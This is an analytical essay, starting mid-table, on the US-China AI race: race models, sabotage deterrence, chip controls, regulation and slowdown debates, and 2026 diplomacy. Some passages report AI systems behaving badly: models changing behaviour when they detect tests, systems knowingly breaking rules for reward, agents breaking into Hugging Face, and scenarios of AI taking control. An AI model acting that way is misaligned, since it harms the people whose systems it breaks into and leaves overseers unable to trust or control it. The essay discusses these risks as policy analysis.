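|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
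| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Danger falls when skill matters more (a higher μ) and when enmity is lower, and it usually rises with the number of teams. It is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This gives some support to the claim that a large lead allows more caution. But against a bitter enemy (e = 1), the leader is fully careful only if its lead is at least 1, which is as much as the rival could add to its score by dropping every precaution.

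In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and the chance that state 1 wins is

**exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]**

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20.

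More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is dangerous for states to learn about each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn they are close. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own when decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Better intelligence about China's laboratories would therefore probably make a gradual contest safer, but it could make a contest decided by a few weeks' lead more dangerous.

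They also consider races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. States then take even less care, because each state's caution partly benefits its rival. This version fits AI better than a race with a single risky launch, since both countries already run powerful models.

The paper's history is less convincing than its mathematics. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists began to conceal their work and the government spent much more. This fits the idea that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive, but the war was also spreading, which alone would explain much of the secrecy and spending.

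In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once and cannot steal, sabotage, attack or negotiate. Nobody can measure e or m for AI. The models are useful for showing the likely direction of a change's effect, but much less useful for estimating the chance of disaster.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and derives three dangers from them.

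One is war. An AI that let its owner dominate a nuclear power would have to neutralise that power's nuclear weapons, so China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could escape this danger in only three ways:

- China might not realise what was at stake. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to.
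- America might hide the project. This would be very hard, given the buildings, electricity and staff it would need.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be close, and neither side could spare time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the results, hurrying gives America no lasting lead. But if they can't, China has more reason to use force.

The next danger is that developers lose control of the AI. To beat every other army and every other AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving developers little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. Losing control of such a system would also be more dangerous, since an AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones.

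Finally, whoever controlled the AI would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier. A project meant to protect democracy from China could end it at home, especially if officials built the system quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if both governments see these dangers, the two are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, with payoffs assigned as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above one in nine. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspectors would miss some cheating.

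The worked game with r at 0 gives a very different answer if the chance of disaster rises to 45 percent when one country hurries and 50 percent when both do. Mutual care is still worth 0.475, but hurrying alone is now worth 0.44, being careful alone 0.11, and a race 0.25. This is also a trust dilemma, and mutual care is worth nearly twice as much as a race. Yet a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will. The trap is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does not show that weak verification would be enough.

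Verification is also harder than the paper suggests. Katzke and Futerman reason that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is not yet part of ordinary economic life. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell models to the public, and they could use the same data centres and many of the same methods for both. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

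Another weakness is that the two governments may not be equally convinced that superintelligence will be decisive. An American official who puts the chance at 20 percent may want a lead as insurance, while Chinese officials who put it at 2 percent may see no reason to start a war over it. In that case America could hurry without much danger of attack. It would still face the other two dangers, and the Chinese officials might change their minds as American models improved.

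Superintelligence might not bring dominance. Mateusz, writing for Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, separates the claim that an AI capable of securing dominance is possible in principle from the claim that the United States can build one soon enough to use it. If only the first is true, the United States might win the race and still be unable to impose its will on China. It did not succeed in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite being far more powerful, and China is much stronger than either. The United States and China could then both end up more heavily armed and more hostile, with neither in control.

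### War games

Role-playing games offer some evidence of how a runner-up might behave. In the best-known one, Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies, choose policies and research, and respond to one another while facilitators decide the consequences. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described lessons from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to sustain, and cybersecurity strongly affected who stayed ahead.

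Katzke and Futerman emphasise another pattern, in which runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. In a passage they quote, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a state that has fallen behind "will likely feel justified in launching" attacks. Without a treaty protecting its independence, it may see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

These games are more useful for identifying plausible motives than for estimating how likely war is. Unlike real governments, the players know that a radically transformative AI may arrive before the game ends, and nobody suffers in a simulated war. Facilitators may also remember the most dramatic games best. The results support Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about what people do once they accept the premise, but they can't show that Chinese leaders accept it.

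### Deterrence by sabotage

A runner-up could also damage the leader's project without starting a full-scale war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing a system of deterrence on this possibility. The proposal is surprising from Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that warned in 2021 of America's window of vulnerability, and from Wang, who had run the "AI War" advertisement weeks before the paper appeared.

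They fear the beliefs that correspond to r = 0 in the worked game. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. Their answer is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

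1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate the others, and they could not rely on its promises not to.
2. The others would therefore try to disable its project before it succeeded, beginning with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing data centres.
3. They would be able to do so, because leading AI projects need huge, expensive data centres, depend on fragile supply chains and are poorly protected against spies.
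4. Since every state would expect this, none would try to seize a monopoly.

The planned trigger is AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, a form of recursive self-improvement. Governments would announce in advance how they would escalate, share information about their data centres, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panicked.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that threats of sabotage lack several features that make nuclear deterrence work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps, and a country could stay just short of whatever its rival would punish. The saboteur also can't be confident of success, because the victim can rebuild or move the work elsewhere. The victim can make threats too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack,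 so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the plan, replies that some of these comparisons are irrelevant. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, whereas a saboteur acts first, so it does not matter whether the victim can tell who did it. The paper adds that vague threats can work. American officials have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The paper also argues that the danger of escalation comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

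That last point is fair, but it doesn't show that states could manage the danger. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two mistakes Washington could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. If each government also feared that the other was about to strike, each would have a motive to strike first.

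Analysts also disagree about timing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the approach assumes outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it. Its author, David Abecassis, thinks self-improvement might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. They may be right, but the proposed trigger is already hard to apply. AI coding agents have a crucial role in AI engineering, as Rendall and his co-authors note, so the move from helping researchers to replacing them may have no obvious date.

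Three analysts at RAND, a policy research organisation, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, but ignoring it at least offers a chance of success, so the state might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a defiant state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that the threat could push it towards safer methods. This is a more modest benefit than deterrence, since a series of attacks would only delay the project, and each one could lead to a wider conflict.

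MAIM is still a useful warning to anyone planning an American rush to superintelligence. Even if the threat of sabotage doesn't create stable deterrence, a rival may attempt sabotage, so a plan that assumes no one will disrupt the US lead is incomplete.

### The triple risk and the case for a large lead

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) considers it less likely than Katzke and Futerman do that a country would start a preventive war. The three risks in its title are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that AI escapes human control. The risk of losing is easy to overlook because people who call for a race tend to picture winning it.

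Among the paths to war, Rendall and colleagues worry most about miscalculation. One side might secretly disable the other's systems, so that both entered a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared an AI-assisted first strike might be quicker to use its nuclear weapons, even if the fear was unfounded. Faster military AI would also leave leaders less time to think, and a weaker state might let machines make launch decisions. They think deliberate preventive war is less likely, because most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and because attacking a nuclear power over computer research would be an extraordinary gamble. The exception is if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive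 strategic advantage.

The control problem arises because developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and very different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Some current models can often tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. Rendall and his co-authors also cite the investigations of the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. A race would leave less time to solve these problems and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

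They want the United States to do more safety research and share the results, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. This is more modest than a ban on superintelligence, which they expect better algorithms to undermine eventually. The United States also shared safety information during the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for methods of testing AI or detecting deception, but less well for methods that make a model follow instructions reliably. Those also make the model more useful, so sharing them could help a rival catch up.

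*The IAEA Solution* analyses a broader bargain, in which the country behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would keep such a pact out of self-interest. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is within a certain range.

The claim that American haste will provoke China is also less certain than the paper implies. Washington has restricted China's access to chips since 2022, but there is still no public sign of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. So far, the evidence fits the version of the worked game in which only one side hurries.

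The most important reply to these warnings is Aschenbrenner's argument that a "healthy lead" would give the United States time for safety and that it could then negotiate from strength. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports his argument, because in it the leader's caution grows with its lead.

Rendall and his co-authors object that the plan depends on many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then accept American terms or collapse without intolerable harm. The American government would have to use its lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. Models also disagree about whether larger gaps are safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a laggard avoids risky technology until it catches up if the two sides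 are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high, perhaps because a country that expects ruin has little to lose by taking risks.

How a country gets its lead matters as much as the size of the lead. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead. If better security keeps them there, they can spend six months on safety and still finish first. Suppose instead that they hurry and reach superintelligence four months sooner, and that Chinese laboratories speed up just as much in response. The lead is still eight months, but both countries have four fewer months to learn how to control what they are building.

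## Which decisions has the language of races and windows shaped?

American governments have tried to lengthen the country's lead mainly by holding China back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a conference organised by Eric Schmidt's think tank that staying "a couple of generations ahead" in chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them, and it would normally refuse those licences.

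A policy can match a speech without being caused by it, so the timing, the details and the other possible reasons for each of these decisions help show whether the language shaped it.

### Three decisions about chips

The details of the 2022 controls fit Sullivan's words closely. Under the older approach, Washington let China buy better technology as America's own improved, so long as China stayed behind. The Commerce Department instead set fixed technical limits, so each new generation of American chips would widen the gap. Officials who only wanted to stay a few years ahead would have had little reason to fix the limits. This is the kind of match Khong looked for, and it is good evidence that the aim of a large lead shaped the policy.

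The department justified the controls by saying that China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Those reasons could justify some controls even if nobody thought of AI as a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks after the controls, so the excitement about AGI that followed can't have caused them, though it may have made them easier to tighten in October 2023.

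In December 2025 President Trump reversed part of the policy by announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. He said the deal would keep America's lead in AI because it left out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. This was close to the approach Sullivan had abandoned, since China could again buy good American chips but not the best ones.

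Supporters of chip sales also used the race to make their case. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of a weaker chip by saying that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack". Sixteen months later, two House committee chairmen accused China of trying to addict American companies to Chinese models.

The administration also had reasons unrelated to a race. It would collect money from the sales, Nvidia had lobbied for them, and both governments were trying to calm a trade war. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a May 2026 forum, describes the easing of chip controls alongside China's suspension of its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. This suggests that the two governments traded one for the other, but it doesn't prove that they did.

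Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China to protect America's lead in AI. Trump allowed the sales while promising to protect the same lead, so that goal cannot explain the choice between the two policies.

So far the H200 decision seems neither to have made Chinese developers dependent on the chip, as its supporters hoped, nor to have helped them catch up, as its critics feared, because they have ordered so few. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips instead.

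On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of compute. This fits the aim of a large lead much better than the H200 decision does, because a company barred from buying Nvidia's best chips loses little if it can rent thousands of them in Malaysia. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

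The rule also came out during a political scandal involving Nvidia, when the administration had reason to look strict. But such rules usually take months to draft, so the scandal more likely affected the rule's timing than its content.

### The race as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation appeal to the race more directly. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments put off safety rules until they have won, believing they can fix any problems later.

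Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that AI matters to national security, and asks whether deregulation would improve it. It would do so only if three assumptions were true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
- The security gained by being first outweighs the dangers of releasing powerful AI in a hurry.

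Abiri disputes the first with results from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Running a model of a given ability also became 280 times cheaper in about two years. Abiri concludes that America would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit. Such scores can understate a lead, but even the average lead of seven months reported by Epoch AI is short.

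A supporter of deregulation can use the same evidence to argue the opposite. If America were ten years ahead, a rule that delayed it by six months would hardly matter, but the same delay would use up most of an eight-month lead. The shorter the lead, the more it matters how much delay rules actually cause.

Abiri argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" instead of killing the car industry. This is also a historical analogy, and not a very close one. Emissions rules rewarded companies for making a different product, and Tesla earned billions of dollars by selling its surplus credits to other carmakers. AI companies would not earn money like that by passing a safety test.

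The claim that regulation would lose the race is too vague to assess until somebody says which rule they mean and estimates how many days it would add. Under an order Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks developers to submit certain frontier models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. If Congress made this review compulsory, a release would be delayed by about a month at most, and engineers could work on the next model in the meantime. A licensing system that stopped companies from training models without permission could delay them much longer.

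On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would first help hackers and propagandists, then make biological weapons easier to build, and finally leave developers unable to control AGI. For the opposing view, Abiri cites Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who consider it critical that AI breakthroughs happen in the United States. Both views could be right if American companies can make those breakthroughs under supervision.

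Abiri also attacks the view that a month of extra speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Many politicians hold a less extreme position. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned in September 2026 that with too much regulation "we'll lose the race to China", but added that "we have to strike the right balance", KSL reports.

#### Did the argument change any decisions?

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the White House said the order's requirements threatened American technological leadership. The decision fits the language of the race, but the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order partly because, it said, the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

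In California, opponents of the AI safety bill SB 1047 warned that it would help China, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. But his main objection was that it applied to the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed a milder safety law, although the warnings about China had continued.

In 2025 the race argument failed to secure a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, despite having powerful backers. The House passed the ban in May, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had several objections, including that the ban might override state laws protecting children and musicians.

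Abiri sees a weaker version of the same pattern in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to make companies get a licence before offering any generative AI, but kept security reviews and political censorship. Competition with America may have been one reason and a weak economy another. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from its public statements and successive drafts of the rules.

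### Does the language change people's minds?

In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe used an experiment within a survey of 2,000 American adults to test how different messages affected people's views on AI. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist message, a message about the dangers of an arms race, or one about the common interests of humanity. Only the message about danger had a clear effect, a 27 percent drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI.

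Every participant had read about an arms race, so the experiment could not show how people would have answered if they hadn't. It also did not vary how much time was left, and it tested the public, not officials. The research that The Strategist cites found that historical analogies moved opinion by about 7 percent, but it concerned foreign policy more generally. Neither result shows whether hearing that only two years remain makes anyone more willing to take risks with AI.

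Polls suggest that years of talk about a race with China have not persuaded most Americans to put speed first. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Schmidt's think tank, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI down, and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to KSL. These polls can't show that the talk had no effect, because support for caution might have been higher without it.

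### The dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*).

Dario Amodei took up the cause two months later. In 2025 he had argued that chip controls would help America keep its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers also needed time to make AI safe. He said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

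Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
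2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. The company has commercial interests on both sides of this argument. It is close to the front of the industry, so it could benefit if everyone slowed down together. But it was also preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion, and investors who pay that much expect growth.

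Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, replied that a country could win the race either by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatened both. An open-weight model could not meet Amodei's requirements because nobody can recall it after release.

Leavy's argument about open-weight models is weak. Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, but Qwen became popular while American companies were moving at full speed and keeping their best models closed. Moving faster would not make them publish those models. Leavy's argument about superintelligence is stronger, because the gap will shrink if American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones do not.

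If American AI development stopped, the American lead over China may shrink more slowly than people expect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after a stop. Chinese laboratories would have no new American models to distil or methods to adopt. On these figures, China would lose between one-third and two-thirds of its speed.

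That estimate is a judgement, but many opponents of a slowdown should find it plausible because they attribute much of China's progress to distillation. They can't easily argue both that China depends on copying and that it would progress just as fast with nothing new to copy.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

A slowdown that China joined would avoid this problem. The two governments held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026, though not about slowing it down. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held their first AI dialogue under the countries' trade mechanism shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but the new talks led to a more regular arrangement.

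By the end of the visit on 25 September, Trump and Xi had agreed to a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the technology "artificial intelligence".

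*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The comparison is apt in that rivals can use a hotline without trusting each other. But the leaders of 1963 knew what kind of emergency they had in mind, while the White House has not said what counts as an AI incident. A less encouraging precedent is from February 2023, when China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

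The day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not put "brakes" on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we’re leading by a lot." Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

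These statements left the agreement in place, since it committed the two countries only to talk and set up a channel, but made a joint slowdown much less likely. Trump's reasoning was also the opposite of the usual closing-window argument, because he thought America's lead was large. Aschenbrenner and Amodei see a large lead as a chance to be careful, but Trump had called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax", so he saw little reason to use the lead to work on safety.

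At home, Trump preferred voluntary measures. By 2 October he had announced an accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to those in his own plan for outside evaluators.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two countries share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

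On 20 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The scope was unclear because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first could rule out air defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, while the second might leave most armed drones unaffected. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more but is vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work.

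The two governments reached agreements despite believing they were in a race, but that belief may have affected what they agreed about. Neither the incident channel nor the military understanding requires anyone to develop AI more slowly. Bessent emphasised that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

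### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would go further, but rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

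Amodei, then, treats the race with China as a reason to limit a slowdown, not to rule one out. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, which would be reason enough for a company acting alone to keep its delay short.

The AI Futures Project modelled the effects by the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

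Waiting periods could do more:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that developers keep to the waiting period. If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic's training delay barely helps China. It also does very little for safety, except as a precedent for longer delays.

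### One short lead, opposite conclusions

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Supporters of haste also argue from the shortness of the lead, but they conclude that the United States must not give up any of it.

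| Extra time needed for safety | Who takes this view | What follows if the lead is worth about a year at most |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Trump, who dismisses the danger | Keep going at full speed |
| A year or two | Amodei | Slow down, protect the lead with export controls, and seek China's cooperation |
| Many years | Lifland | Seek an agreement with China as soon as possible |

More accurate tests of Chinese models would therefore not settle the argument. Even if everyone agreed that China was eight months behind, they would still disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

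In an AI Futures Project example with illustrative numbers, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans. If the US slows down as much as it can while staying ahead of China, the chance falls to about 40 percent. Someone can therefore consider a domestic slowdown very valuable and still think it nowhere near enough.

Amodei's plan has a similar difficulty. He wants an extra year or two, but if China could catch up within about a year, America can't take that much time on its own and stay ahead. He needs a longer lead or China's cooperation, and he asks for both. Export controls might help, since Washington could offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. But they could also convince Beijing that any agreement was really meant to keep China behind.

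Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

If the United States paused for most of a year to negotiate and the talks then failed, it would have little of its lead left for a later slowdown. The AI Futures Project itself argues that slowing down is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. In the summer, members of the group disagreed about whether to begin an aggressive slowdown immediately.

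The best answer from supporters of a slowdown is that hurrying could also lose the United States its lead, through theft. If American companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the country might have a larger lead when it mattered most.
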